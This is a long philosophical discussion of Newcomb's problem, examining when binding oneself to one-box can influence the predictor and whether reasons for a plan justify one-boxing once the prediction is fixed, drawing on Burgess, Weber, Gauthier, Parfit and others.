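In his 1969 essay, Nozick discussed two other cases, one about a vaccine and one about two brothers, in which a person's act is evidence about something it does not influence. He thought it clear that the person should follow the dominance principle in both, and he asked one-boxers what difference makes it right to follow the principle in those cases but not in Newcomb's problem.

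Many two-boxers say there is no relevant difference in causal structure between Newcomb's problem and common-cause cases. Gibbard and Harper say that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as their case about King Solomon, in which a ruler's personality causes both his misdeeds and the revolts against him. Schmidtz and Wright likewise say that its causal structure is relevantly like that of another of Nozick's cases, in which a man who may have inherited a fatal disease is choosing a career.

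Early binding does seem to reveal a difference between Newcomb's problem and the medical cases. In each, an earlier common cause explains both the agent's choice and the outcome she cares about. In the medical cases that cause is a gene, which she can't change, but in Newcomb's problem it is her state of mind when the predictor examines her, which she may be able to change. Greene makes a similar distinction in discussing a case where a medical condition causes both smoking and cancer. Greene says that if the smoker's decision theory had any effect on the condition, this would be a classic Newcomb problem and not a medical one.

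A two-boxer can accept all of this. Nozick asked for a difference that bears on whether to follow the dominance principle, and Yudkowsky's difference bears on Monday's choice. The two-boxer doesn't follow the principle on Monday either, because binding influences the prediction. By Wednesday she can't change the prediction, just as the gum-chewer can't change her genes, so the principle applies in both cases and she should take both boxes. The comparison with gum explains why she would pay $979,000 for a device in one case and nothing in the other, but it gives her no reason to give up the $1,000 on Wednesday.

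*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes a related point from the causal decision theorist James Joyce. In his example, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse an offer of $1,000. Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Joyce says that Rachel can admit she wishes she were the refusing type, since Irene is rich, but that she is then "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". In the same way, someone who failed to bind herself on Monday can regret it on Wednesday and still be right to take both boxes. Yudkowsky objects that the predictor cares only about what Irene will choose, not about her type or how she reasons, and that Rachel could choose the same thing.

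Yudkowsky also considers whether the causal decision theorist is dynamically inconsistent, which means preferring a plan at one time but preferring to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out. She can reply that, unlike Ulysses, she has the same preferences on both days, and that only the effect of settling on both boxes changes. Doing so on Monday costs her the million, while doing so on Wednesday gains her $1,000.

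Yudkowsky answers that people who bind themselves and people who one-box on the spot leave with the same amount of money, so it shouldn't matter when they decide. The two groups do leave with the same amount, but compared with what she would have got by acting otherwise, the agent who binds herself on Monday is about $979,000 better off, while the one who one-boxes on Wednesday is $1,000 worse off. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he hasn't yet justified looking only at outcomes, and at this point claims only to have shown that the two problems differ in structure.

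Viger, Hoefer and Viger argue against separating Monday from Wednesday. They say that a rational person's states of mind are coherent over time and that decisions are extended processes, like a golf swing, which must include a follow-through after the ball has gone. They think this coherence links the player's choice to the prediction, and that the usual argument for two-boxing overlooks it. The comparison explains well why the predictor succeeds. But a golfer needs to follow through because a swing that is going to stop short is already different when the club meets the ball. If someone grabbed her arm just after impact, the ball would still land in the same place.

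Using early binding to justify one-boxing on Wednesday faces a further problem. Meacham describes a version of the game in which the predictor makes his prediction before the agent is born. She can't influence it by binding herself, so Yudkowsky's contrast with the gum case disappears. If one-boxing is rational only because of that contrast, she should take both boxes in this version, however reliable the predictor is. One-boxers who are impressed by his track record will not want to accept that conclusion.

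## When the binding must happen, and what it must be able to affect

Binding herself to one-box helps the agent only if it can still affect what the predictor does. If he made his forecast before she was born, she can never influence it. If he is going to examine her on Tuesday, she has all of Monday to bind herself. The same condition applies to the many versions of the game that fall between these two.

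### From hearing of the game to taking a box

With times filled in, the game has six steps:

1. On Monday morning, the agent learns of the game.
2. On Monday afternoon, she binds herself to take one box.
3. On Tuesday morning, the predictor examines her and gathers his evidence.
4. At noon, he makes his forecast.
5. On Tuesday evening, he puts M in the opaque box or leaves it empty.
6. On Wednesday, she faces the boxes and chooses.

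Suppose the agent puts off seeing her lawyer until Tuesday afternoon, after the forecast has been made. She still has a night before she chooses, and the opaque box is still empty whatever the forecast was. But she is too late to affect the forecast unless the predictor looks at her again.

Burgess divides the problem into two stages, with the boundary at step 3, when the predictor has gained the information he will use. Burgess advises the agent to commit herself before that point and to take both boxes after it. On this division, waiting to commit until Tuesday evening, when any money goes into the box, or until Wednesday, when she chooses, would be too late.

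The same boundary exists in Kavka's toxin puzzle, where the scanner reads your intention at midnight and you are due to drink the next afternoon. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, points out that the two puzzles are alike, and they are also alike in timing. If the contract allowed you to hire a hitman to make sure you drank, you would need to hire him before midnight. Hiring him the next morning would force you to drink the toxin without helping you win the million.

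### Old evidence and revisable forecasts

Binding before the forecast is not always early enough. Suppose the predictor will make his forecast on Tuesday, but will base it entirely on a personality questionnaire that the agent filled in ten years ago. Signing a contract on Monday can't change her old answers, so he will make the same forecast whether she signs or not. q_b and q_u are therefore equal, and binding costs her K without improving her chance of a favorable forecast. If she signs and her answers were typical of a two-boxer, she will get nothing instead of $1,000.

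Binding can sometimes come after the forecast. Suppose the predictor forecast two-boxing last week and left the box empty, but plans to revise his forecast on Tuesday if he learns anything new. On Monday the agent signs a contract to one-box. On Tuesday the predictor finds out about it, revises his forecast and puts the million in. Her contract caused the money to be there, even though she signed it after the first forecast.

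The table compares four predictors. In the first and third rows, the predictor is 99% accurate about people who bind themselves and about people who don't.

| What the predictor does | Does Monday's binding come before his first forecast? | Can it influence his final forecast? | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines her on Tuesday and then forecasts | Yes | Yes | $979,000 |
| Forecasts on Tuesday from an old questionnaire | Yes | No | −$1,000 |
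| Forecast last week, and will re-examine her on Tuesday | No | Yes | $979,000 |
| Forecast last week, and will not change it | No | No | −$1,000 |

The gain depends on the third column and not at all on the second.

Burgess's definition can handle the questionnaire and the revisable forecast. With the questionnaire, the predictor gained his information ten years ago, so the agent has been in the second stage ever since. With the revisable forecast, he has yet to gain some of the information he will use, so she is still in the first stage. The definition has more trouble with a genetic predictor. Suppose the agent binds herself by contract on Monday, and on Tuesday morning the predictor takes a blood sample and forecasts from her genes. By Burgess's definition she bound herself in the first stage, because he had not yet gathered his evidence, but the contract can't change what the blood test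 shows. The agent therefore needs to ask whether anything she does can still affect what the predictor will find. This report uses "cut-off" to mean the moment after which nothing she does can affect it, and with a genetic predictor that moment passed long before Monday.

A predictor can also combine old and new evidence. Say there is a 70% chance that he will rely on the questionnaire and a 30% chance that he will rely on Tuesday's examination. Binding then raises the probability of a one-box prediction by 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294, and is worth $293,000. Binding is worth less if he is more likely to rely on the questionnaire. If an agent's history is well known, her chance to influence the prediction may shrink gradually over the years rather than disappear all at once.

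Governments can face a similar problem of timing. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb’s paradox*, describes an example by the philosopher John Broome in which a government is deciding whether to expand the money supply. The results, with the government's ranking of them, are:

| | The public expects no expansion | The public expects an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Don't expand | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
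| Expand | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

Expanding is better for the government whatever the public expects, just as two-boxing is better whatever was predicted. A public that understands the government's incentives will expect an expansion, so the government gets inflation. It could do better by passing a law against expansion, if people learn of the law before they form their expectations. If the law comes after businesses and workers have agreed on prices and wages in anticipation of an expansion, the government has bound itself to cause a recession. It is then in the same position as the agent who binds herself after the questionnaire has marked her as a two-boxer.

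### A predictor who foresees the binding

The case is harder if the predictor examines the agent on Sunday, before she has heard of the game, and never looks at her again. From that examination, he can predict with 99% accuracy whether she will bind herself on Monday. He fills the opaque box if he expects her to bind herself, because he knows she will then take only that box. Otherwise, he expects her to take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty.

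People who bind themselves in this version nearly always leave with the million, and people who don't nearly always leave with $1,000. It can therefore look as if binding works just as well as before. But nothing the agent does on Monday affects what the predictor learned on Sunday. Let x be her probability that he expected her to bind herself. Then

U(bind) = xM

U(don't bind) = xM + K

A causal decision theorist declines to bind herself. Her choice at the lawyer's office has the same structure as the Newcomb problem she will face two days later. Binding, like one-boxing, is strong evidence of a favorable prediction but has no effect on it.

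The third premise of the argument for binding is that the predictor is more likely to predict one-boxing if the agent binds herself. For Sunday's predictor, this is true only as a claim about evidence. The probability that he predicted one-boxing is 0.99 given that she binds herself and 0.01 given that she doesn't. But the argument requires the causal probabilities q_b and q_u, which both equal x.

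An agent who had heard of the game on Saturday could have bound herself before the predictor examined her, and a causal decision theorist would have done so. Because he predicts her choice in advance, the cut-off for binding is Sunday rather than Tuesday. If he also comes back on Tuesday and empties the box unless he finds a contract, the cut-off is Tuesday again, and signing is worth almost the whole million.

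Planning to bind oneself does not meet the deadline either. Suppose the predictor examines the agent at noon on Monday and her appointment with the lawyer is at one. If he finds at noon that she intends to keep the appointment, he will put the money in the box. But by one o'clock, signing would cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing. She can foresee this in the morning, so she has the same difficulty forming the intention as someone trying to intend to drink Kavka's toxin. To be sure of influencing the predictor, she needs to move the appointment to before noon.

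The same limit applies to a computer program that can rewrite itself or write a successor. The Arbital entry *Son of CDT* considers a program that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and expects its successor to face Newcomb's problem. The program writes a successor that one-boxes only if the predictor examined the successor's own code. If the predictor examined only the original program, the new code came too late to affect the prediction, so the original has no causal reason to make its successor give up the $1,000. The entry says that the time when the original outputs the code becomes "a special moment of magical significance" for the successor. A causal decision theorist could answer that nothing about it is magical, because the new code didn't exist before then and so couldn't have caused any earlier prediction.

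Someone may object that the predictor could have worked out on Sunday what the program would write on Monday. This is the same as the case of the foreseen contract, and the same answer applies to the program as to the agent.

### Not knowing whether it is too late

An agent who has just heard of the game may have no idea whether the predictor has already examined her. Let p be her probability that the cut-off still lies ahead. If it does, the opaque box will be full with probability q_b if she binds herself and q_u if she doesn't. If the cut-off has passed, the box is full, or is going to be, with some probability x that she can't influence. So

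U(bind) = p·q_b·M + (1 − p)xM

U(don't bind) = p·q_u·M + (1 − p)xM + K

The terms with x are the same in both lines, and binding is better when

p(q_b − q_u)M > K

This is the earlier inequality with the gain multiplied by p, the chance of being in time. With q_b at 0.99 and q_u at 0.01, p must exceed 1,000/980,000, or about 0.00102. An agent who thinks she has a 1 in 500 chance of still being in time should therefore bind herself.

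| Probability that the cut-off lies ahead | Expected gain from binding |
|---|---|
| 100% | $979,000 |
| 50% | $489,000 |
| 10% | $97,000 |
| 1% | $8,800 |
| 0.1% | −$20 |
| 0% | −$1,000 |

A less accurate predictor raises the threshold. If he is right only 60% of the time about each group, p has to exceed 0.5%, and if he is right 51% of the time, it has to exceed 5%.

Given these figures, she probably also shouldn't spend long finding out whether she is in time. Suppose p is 50% and someone offers to tell her for certain whether the cut-off has passed. The answer changes what she does only if it has passed, in which case it saves her from giving up $1,000 for nothing. The information is therefore worth only $500 to her. But if there is a 1% chance that the predictor will examine her during the next hour, putting off the contract for that hour costs her about $9,800 in expectation.

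This is consistent with taking both boxes when the prediction is known to be fixed. The agent who binds herself at p = 1% knows she will probably waste $1,000, but the prize is large enough to make that a reasonable price for a small chance of influencing the prediction.

### Weber's predictor, who may look again

So far the agent has been unsure about timing before she reaches the boxes. Weber considers an agent who is still unsure when she chooses. He models the problem as a game between her and a "superior being" who wants his predictions to be correct. The being first puts M in the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the agent then chooses without knowing which. She believes that, with probability p, the being will afterwards be able to see her choice and change the contents to match it.

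If he does get a second move, he will make sure that the box is full for a one-boxer and empty for a two-boxer, because otherwise his prediction would be wrong. Let y be the amount he put in at first, either M or nothing. For an agent who values each extra dollar equally,

U(one box) = pM + (1 − p)y

U(two boxes) = K + (1 − p)y

The unknown amount again makes no difference to the comparison. One-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing if p is at least K/M, which is 0.001. The threshold for binding under uncertainty is almost the same, for the same reason. It is slightly higher because the predictor in that case is only 99% accurate, whereas Weber's being makes no mistakes if he can watch the choice.

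If the being knows p, he can work this out and fill the box in advance for exactly those agents who will take only that box. He then predicts every choice correctly without needing a record of past successes or a theory of psychology. Agents who are confident that the being can't interfere afterwards take both boxes and get $1,000, while those who slightly doubt this take one box and get the million that is already in it.

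Even a being who knew nothing about individual agents could predict accurately. Weber supposes that the agents' values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then 99.9% of agents are above the threshold, so a being who fills every box will be right 99.9% of the time.

Weber also suggests reading p as the degree to which the being can revoke his first move, from 0, where it is final, to 1, where he can always change it. On this reading, the agent profits from the being's inability to commit himself, whereas in the argument for early binding she profits from her own ability to commit. Both have the same causal basis, since in each case she does something before the being settles what is in the box.

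Weber's model doesn't settle the central disagreement over Newcomb's problem, though he presents it as a resolution of the paradox. The problem stipulates that the agent's choice can't affect the contents, so p is 0 and Weber's agent takes both boxes. Most philosophers who favour one box would still favour it at p = 0. The model does explain how two people who both follow the causal rule could choose differently, if one trusted the rules of the game a little less. It may also explain why some people one-box when they first read the story, since anyone who hears that a nearly infallible alien has sealed a box might reasonably put the chance of a trick at more than one in a thousand.

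If extra dollars matter less to the agent as she gets richer, Weber shows that she has two thresholds, depending on what the being first put in the opaque box. Suppose her utility is the square root of the amount she receives. If the box started out empty, she should take only that box if p is above about 3.2%, because two-boxing guarantees her $1,000 that she would badly miss if she ended up with nothing. If it started out full, p need only exceed about 0.05%, because the $1,000 adds very little to the million she will probably have.

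The same assumption makes her more cautious about binding, because a late contract will probably leave her with an empty box and without the $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate and expects people who don't bind themselves to two-box, the probability that the cut-off lies ahead has to exceed about 3.2%, instead of 0.1%, for binding to be worthwhile. "Bind yourself if there is any chance at all" would be bad advice for someone who can't afford to go home with nothing.

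### The Meta-Newcomb problem

In Weber's model and in the binding calculation, the agent learns nothing from her choice about whether the predictor has already moved. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) drops that assumption. The predictor either has already decided whether to fill the opaque box, based on a prediction, or will wait until the agent has chosen and fill it only if she takes one box. In such games he moves first about half the time. A Metapredictor with an excellent record of predicting both the predictor and the agent tells her that either she will take both boxes and the predictor will move after her, or she will take only the opaque box and the predictor has already moved.

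Without the Metapredictor, this would be easy for a causal decision theorist. Let p be her probability that the predictor is still waiting. The calculation is the same as Weber's, and one-boxing is better by pM − K, which is $499,000 at p = 50%.

The Metapredictor's statement makes p depend on what she expects to do. If she expects to take both boxes, she should conclude that the predictor is waiting to see her choice. Taking one box would then cause him to put the million in, so she should take one. But if she expects to take one box, she should conclude that he has already moved and that her choice makes no difference to the contents, so she should take both. Bostrom says that this reasoning leads her back and forth "ad infinitum".

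Meacham calls this kind of problem a case of decision instability, meaning that whichever act the agent supposes she will perform, some other act has a higher expected utility. One-boxing looks $999,000 better if she supposes she will take both boxes, while two-boxing looks only $1,000 better if she supposes she will take one.

The puzzle therefore needs an extremely reliable Metapredictor. Bostrom doesn't say how reliable the Metapredictor is, but suppose he is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. An agent who is sure she will take one box should still think there is a 1% chance that he is wrong and the predictor is waiting. One-boxing is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $9,000 more than two-boxing, so the causal rule gives her no reason to change her mind. The endless back and forth begins only if the Metapredictor is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

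With a better Metapredictor than that, an agent who deliberates at the boxes reaches no stable answer, but she can avoid deliberating there if she hears of the game early enough. Suppose she binds herself to taking one box before the predictor has examined her. If he predicts her choice, he is 99% likely to fill the opaque box, and if he waits and sees her take one box, he is certain to fill it. She doesn't need to know which he will do, and binding can cost her at most the $1,000 in the transparent box.

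## Why the argument gives no reason to one-box once the prediction is fixed

Suppose the agent heard of the game on Monday, did nothing about it, and arrives on Wednesday to find the boxes on the table. A lawyer offers her the same contract that would have been worth $979,000 on Monday. Signing it now would waste money, because it can no longer affect the prediction. But several philosophers think that Monday's reason for committing to one box can still justify taking one box on Wednesday, so we need to identify which part of the argument no longer holds.

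### The same contract on Wednesday

On Monday, the gain from binding was (q_b − q_u)M − K. By Wednesday, q_b and q_u both equal x, her probability that the opaque box is full, so binding is worth xM and taking both boxes is worth xM + K. Signing loses her $1,000 whatever x is, even if the lawyer works for free. She can still bind herself and still foresees that she will otherwise take both boxes, but the argument also requires that binding make the predictor more likely to predict one-boxing, and it no longer does.

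Freely taking one box has the same value as signing, xM, so it also costs her $1,000. The argument for early binding supports one-boxing at this point only with the extra premise that the reason she had on Monday still counts.

### The price of release

An agent who signed the contract on Monday will very probably receive a million dollars because she signed. Yet on Wednesday she would pay up to $1,000 to cancel the contract, because she can expect xM + K without it and only xM with it.

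This is the dynamic inconsistency that Yudkowsky considers, and it arises even though the causal decision theorist wants the same thing on both days. She would most like the predictor to expect her to take one box and then to take two. She can't arrange that on Monday, so she agrees to give up $1,000 to make the million likely. By Wednesday the prediction is fixed, and taking one box would only lose her the $1,000.

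She can foresee this, and so can the predictor. A clause that lets her out of the contract for $200 works like a $200 penalty for two-boxing, which is too small to stop her. For a release price r below $1,000,

U(bind, with release at r) = q_u·M + K − r

If she signs and then buys release for r, she can expect r less than if she had never signed. With a 99% predictor and a release price of $200, that is $10,800 instead of $11,000. If release costs more than $1,000, she won't buy it, so she will take only one box.

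A friend who holds her promise creates the same difficulty. On Wednesday, both of them would gain if he released her for $500.

The contract doesn't have to be completely irrevocable, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a $200 release will become available on Wednesday, and the predictor is 99% accurate about what she will finally do. He then predicts one-boxing with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and signing is still worth about $881,000. But she needs to be fairly confident on Monday that she won't be able to get out cheaply, because she knows she will want to.

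### The comparison with economics

Economists call this a time-consistency problem. Basil Halperin, who has a background in macroeconomics, argues in the LessWrong post *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* that Newcomb's puzzle is nothing more than this. Like Burgess, he recommends committing to one box before the prediction and taking both boxes once it is fixed. He thinks people get confused because they switch between these two points in time without noticing.

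Halperin credits Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982) with first arguing that a central bank faces Newcomb's problem. Broome makes the same comparison, using a government tempted to expand the money supply. Kydland and Prescott analysed the central bank's problem with standard tools in 1977, so Halperin concludes that Newcomb's problem doesn't require a new decision theory.

The government needs an early law against expansion because its reason for passing the law doesn't make expansion any less attractive afterwards.

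But the comparison doesn't settle what to do on Wednesday. Halperin argues that you should take both boxes in the moment because your choice can't alter the atoms in the mystery box. An evidential decision theorist agrees about the atoms but still takes one box. She would also favour one-boxing on Monday, so she has no inconsistency to resolve. Halperin says he can't work out what "causal" and "evidential" decision theory would mean in economics. But the maths he relies on gives his answer only if the probability that the box is full is the same for both acts, which is what the two theories disagree about.

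Halperin is more persuasive about commitment. In some game-theoretic models, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program, which can make cooperation possible. He points out that these models assume a power to commit. If a player could rewrite her program after the other player had read it, she would again be tempted to defect. One commenter replied that agents who can modify their own source code do have this power. But an agent that can rewrite its code once can presumably rewrite it again later. Unless it can also give up that ability, it is in the same position as the agent with the $200 release clause.

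### Keeping to a plan without being bound

Some philosophers think that an agent can rationally take one box on Wednesday because she planned to, even though nothing forces her to. The thesis of McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, as he describes it in *Rethinking rational cooperation*, is that rational agents can coordinate with their future selves by letting plans they have deliberately adopted guide them. He calls this resolute choice. McClennen (1993) argues in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that on the standard theory a rule can be no more than a "maxim", and that people have to settle for second best.

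According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a resolute agent must be able to defend her plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it. This requirement distinguishes resoluteness from stubbornness. The agent's defence is that planning saves resources she values at both times. In Newcomb's problem, a resolute agent who can convince the predictor without a contract saves the lawyer's $500,000 fee, which she values as much on Wednesday as on Monday.

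Whether she can defend the plan on Wednesday depends on what she compares it with. She is $500,000 richer than someone who couldn't trust herself and had to pay the lawyer. But she is $1,000 poorer than she would be if she took the transparent box now, and leaving it doesn't save her any fees. McClennen's defense of one-boxing requires her to compare whole plans on Wednesday, when she has only one choice left to make.

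Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives a reason for comparing them this way. He imagines that his crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help him only if she expects help in return. Gauthier is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so returning the help wouldn't benefit him. If he always does whatever will be best for him from the time of choice onward, he knows he won't return it. He therefore can't sincerely assure her that he will, and because he is a poor liar, he has to harvest alone.

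Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all of its effects, including the acts it makes possible. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, and an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. So the farmer should help his neighbour, even though by then doing so only makes him worse off. But he should commit himself only if he expects to be better off making and keeping the commitment than making none.

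By this standard, you should drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle, and Gauthier argues for this by considering a way to bind yourself. Suppose that before midnight you could have yourself strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. If this would convince the billionaire, the million dollars would be worth a miserable night. But then, Gauthier says, it would surely be rational just to decide to drink and avoid the miserable night. The corresponding argument in Newcomb's problem is that if it is rational to pay a lawyer on Monday, it is even better to decide on Monday to take one box and then do it.

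This comes closest to turning the argument for early binding into a reason to one-box on Wednesday. But if you have only made up your mind, you still have a decision to make at eight o'clock, which you don't have on the couch. Deciding is the easier method only if your decision will hold, and a clear-sighted agent can count on that only if it will be rational to drink at eight, which is what Gauthier is trying to prove.

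Gauthier expects this objection. He answers that on the objector's account a rational person has to find a way around her own rationality, whereas on his she doesn't. That would make a theory attractive, but it doesn't show that drinking is rational. Gauthier also concedes that his account can't guarantee that people who act on their reasons will have the best lives open to them, because they deliberate from different points in time.

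### Parfit's reply

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that a disposition can be worth having, and rational to acquire, even though it is irrational to act on it. In his main example, two people on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and plans to enslave the other with threats, so the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, whatever the consequences. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Parfit's view, it would be irrational to refuse, even though it was rational to become someone who ignores threats.

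Gauthier at first accepted that it was, but later revised his view. Parfit distinguishes three versions, which also give different answers in Newcomb's problem. The last column covers an agent who acquired a disposition to one-box on Monday and is still free to take both boxes.

| Acting on the disposition is rational if the agent... | Refuse the coconut? | Take one box on Wednesday? |
|---|---|---|
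| acquired it in the reasonable belief that this would make her life go better | Yes | Yes |
| has reason to believe that acquiring it did make her life go better | Only if it brought her enough benefit in the past | Yes, unless she learns that the opaque box is empty |
| has reason to believe that having it now is making her life go better | No | No |

On the version in the bottom row, one-boxing isn't rational on Wednesday, because the prediction has already been made and the disposition can now only cost her $1,000. To defend one-boxing, Gauthier needs a version in which past benefits count.

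Parfit therefore changes the story. Ignoring threats once saved the man's life, so the disposition has done him more good than harm. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, and if he hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. If past benefits make it rational to act on a disposition, he should refuse and die. Parfit thinks this can't be right, since the earlier benefit gives the man no reason to get himself killed now.

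Losing $1,000 is much less serious than being blown up, and some of the example's force comes from how much is at stake. But Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The agent has already received whatever benefit the disposition was going to bring, and acting on it now only means losing $1,000. If acting on the disposition is a mistake in the example, it is also a mistake here, though a less serious one.

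Gauthier also argues that if we accept a policy, we can't consistently call the acts it requires irrational. Parfit replies that a successful policy requires only the disposition, and that the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". This seems right about Newcomb's problem, even though the predictor is trying to foresee an act, because he fills the box based on what he finds on Tuesday. If the agent died in her sleep that night, the million would still be in the box in the morning.

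Parfit also reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier had originally argued that, by the standard theory of self-interest, we should replace that theory with his, because we would be better off believing his. Kagan pointed out that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, since they conflict, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what we should believe by its standard. The same objection applies to anyone who argues that one-boxing must be rational on Wednesday because becoming a one-boxer on Monday is rational by causal decision theory's own standard.

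In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell uses Parfit's argument against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had said that Rachel, who takes both boxes, envies Irene, who takes one, only for her choice. Chappell answers that Rachel doesn't envy the choice at all, because she would like to have had Irene's disposition when the predictor was looking and then to surprise him by taking both boxes.

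A commenter objected that Chappell's examples punish people for how they think, whereas the decision theories he is criticising are meant for situations where only what you would do matters. This is a fair complaint about the example in which a demon tortures people for being too rational. But it doesn't apply to the man with the bomb, who cares whether his victim will give in but not why.

### Being disposed to one-box and one-boxing

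*Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?* (Pruss 2010) distinguishes being disposed to one-box from actually one-boxing. In its example, Tamara has taken both boxes and got $1,000. If she had been disposed to one-box, she would have got a lot more, because the predictor would probably have noticed and filled the opaque box. But if she had one-boxed, she would have got nothing, because the opaque box was empty.

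If Tamara had bound herself on Monday, she would have been disposed to take one box when the prediction was made. By Wednesday the prediction was fixed, and she could choose only how many boxes to take. So "she would be rich if she were a one-boxer" is true if it is about her disposition, but false if it is about her choice on Wednesday.

Pruss adds that a disposition to two-box could also be valuable, for instance if a two-boxing philosopher became dictator and killed everyone who lacked it. If being rewarded for a disposition were enough to make acting on it rational, whether it is rational to take the extra $1,000 could depend on which disposition was rewarded.

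Pruss's claim about the act assumes that the predictor would have made the same prediction if Tamara had chosen differently. Pruss thinks that if the prediction depended on her choice, the choice would probably help to explain the prediction, and a causal decision theorist should then take one box.

### Can the choice be separated from the prediction?

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, deny that Tamara would have got less by taking one box. In their view, the coherence they compare to a golf swing makes her psychological make-up at the time of the predictor's interview a common cause of his prediction and her choice. They argue that if she had taken one box, her make-up would have had to be different, the predictor would have picked up on the difference, and she would have got the million. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because we adjust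 the past to fit the act we imagine.

Lewis handled counterfactuals differently. To suppose that someone acted otherwise, he imagined a tiny miracle just before the act and left the earlier past unchanged. Viger and colleagues say this creates a dilemma in Newcomb's problem. If the miracle doesn't affect the predictor, his prediction is wrong, contrary to his stipulated success rate. If it does, the contents of the box change along with the choice. They add that a sudden switch would be inconsistent with the player's psychological history, and so irrational.

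The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong, and his record covers only choices that people actually make. His success could be lawful and not just luck, as Viger and colleagues insist, even if the choice has no effect on the prediction. A barometer is lawfully reliable because changes in air pressure affect both the needle and the weather, but pushing the needle to "fair" with your finger won't stop the rain. Likewise, if a common cause explains both the choice and the prediction, changing only the choice leaves the prediction as it was. Viger and colleagues agree that the final choice "does not cause there to be a million dollars in the box".

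Defenders of the argument can reply that a rational player can't change only her choice, because it has to cohere with everything else about her, but this requirement doesn't favour one box. A lifelong two-boxer whose whole outlook leads her to take the extra $1,000 would be acting out of character if she left it, so coherence would at most give her a reason to do what she was already going to do.

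Viger and colleagues discuss a player who falls ill just before the game, so that a friend whom the predictor never interviewed takes her place. They agree that the friend should take both boxes, and they consider it a virtue of their account that it distinguishes her from the original player. But the friend faces the same boxes with the same contents, and neither woman can change them. The relevant difference is that only the original player's choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box. Viger and colleagues say they aren't defending an evidence-based decision theory, so it is hard to see why that difference should change what the original player ought to do.

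In their other variation, the player can take the million and go home, or first take $1,000 from the other box, whose lid is connected to a trap door that drops the million out of reach 99% of the time. They suspect that very few two-boxers would be tempted by the $1,000, and they think this game is close to Newcomb's problem. They are probably right about the two-boxers, but the causal rule explains that choice. Lifting the lid usually makes the million fall, so taking the $1,000 first is worth $11,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 for leaving it. In Newcomb's problem, taking the transparent box has no effect on the opaque one.

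Their advice is to commit to one box at the outset and then follow through. A causal decision theorist can accept the advice to commit if "the outset" means before the interview. But she needs a further reason to follow through, as does the golfer who has already hit the ball.

### Reasons for plans and reasons for acts

Gauthier and Parfit agree that it can be rational to adopt a plan that includes an act that disadvantages the agent, and that the act still disadvantages her when the time comes. They disagree about whether a reason for adopting the plan is also a reason for performing each act in it. Gauthier thinks it is, provided the agent is better off than if she had made no commitment, while Parfit thinks an act needs a reason of its own.

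The philosopher Arif Ahmed challenges Parfit's side. As *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* explains, the simplest case for two-boxing rests on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports the same principle for *sequences* of choices. He then describes a game in which causal decision theory violates the principle for sequences, and concludes that nothing supports the original principle.

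One possible answer is that an agent can perform an act now, but she can't perform a whole sequence now unless she can bind herself. If she can bind herself, she can use causal decision theory to evaluate the sequence as a single option, and in Newcomb's problem she should then choose the sequence that ends with taking one box. If she can't, she has to decide on Wednesday what to do then. Someone who agrees with Gauthier will say that this just assumes that reasons for the sequence don't carry over. Neither side seems to have an argument that the other must accept.

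Even if Gauthier is right, he has defended one-boxing only for an agent who made her plan before the cut-off. The player in the standard problem has no such plan. If she adopts one once she faces the boxes, she ends up $1,000 worse off than if she had made no commitment, so her plan fails the test Gauthier sets in *Assure and Threaten*. Burgess's advice to take both boxes at that stage is therefore compatible with Gauthier's test. One-boxing would be rational for her only under a theory that requires her to carry out a plan she never made, as theories that evaluate policies instead of acts do.

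## What Gibbard and Harper concede, and whether binding answers the charge of poverty

The player in the standard problem gets no warning before the prediction, so she has no chance to bind herself to taking one box. If she follows the causal rule, she takes both boxes and very probably gets $1,000, while one-boxers get $1,000,000. One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Oesterheld and Conitzer, writing in the Philosophical Quarterly, describe the smaller payoff as an argument against causal decision theory, whose followers tend to "walk away with less money than evidential decision theorists".

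Early binding seems to give two-boxers a reply to the charge of poverty. A causal decision theorist who hears of the game before the prediction commits to one box and gets rich too, so perhaps the player in the standard problem is poor because she heard of it too late, and her theory is not at fault. Gibbard and Harper answered the charge differently.

### The moral that Gibbard and Harper draw

Gibbard and Harper accept that one-boxers get rich. They conclude, in a passage Lewis quotes, that if someone predicts behaviour very well "and rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, a one-boxer's million reflects the predictor's policy and is no evidence that she chose well.

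Gibbard and Harper concede that people who choose rationally can end up far poorer than people who don't. Lewis adds that two-boxers can't claim to be surprised, because they knew what to expect.

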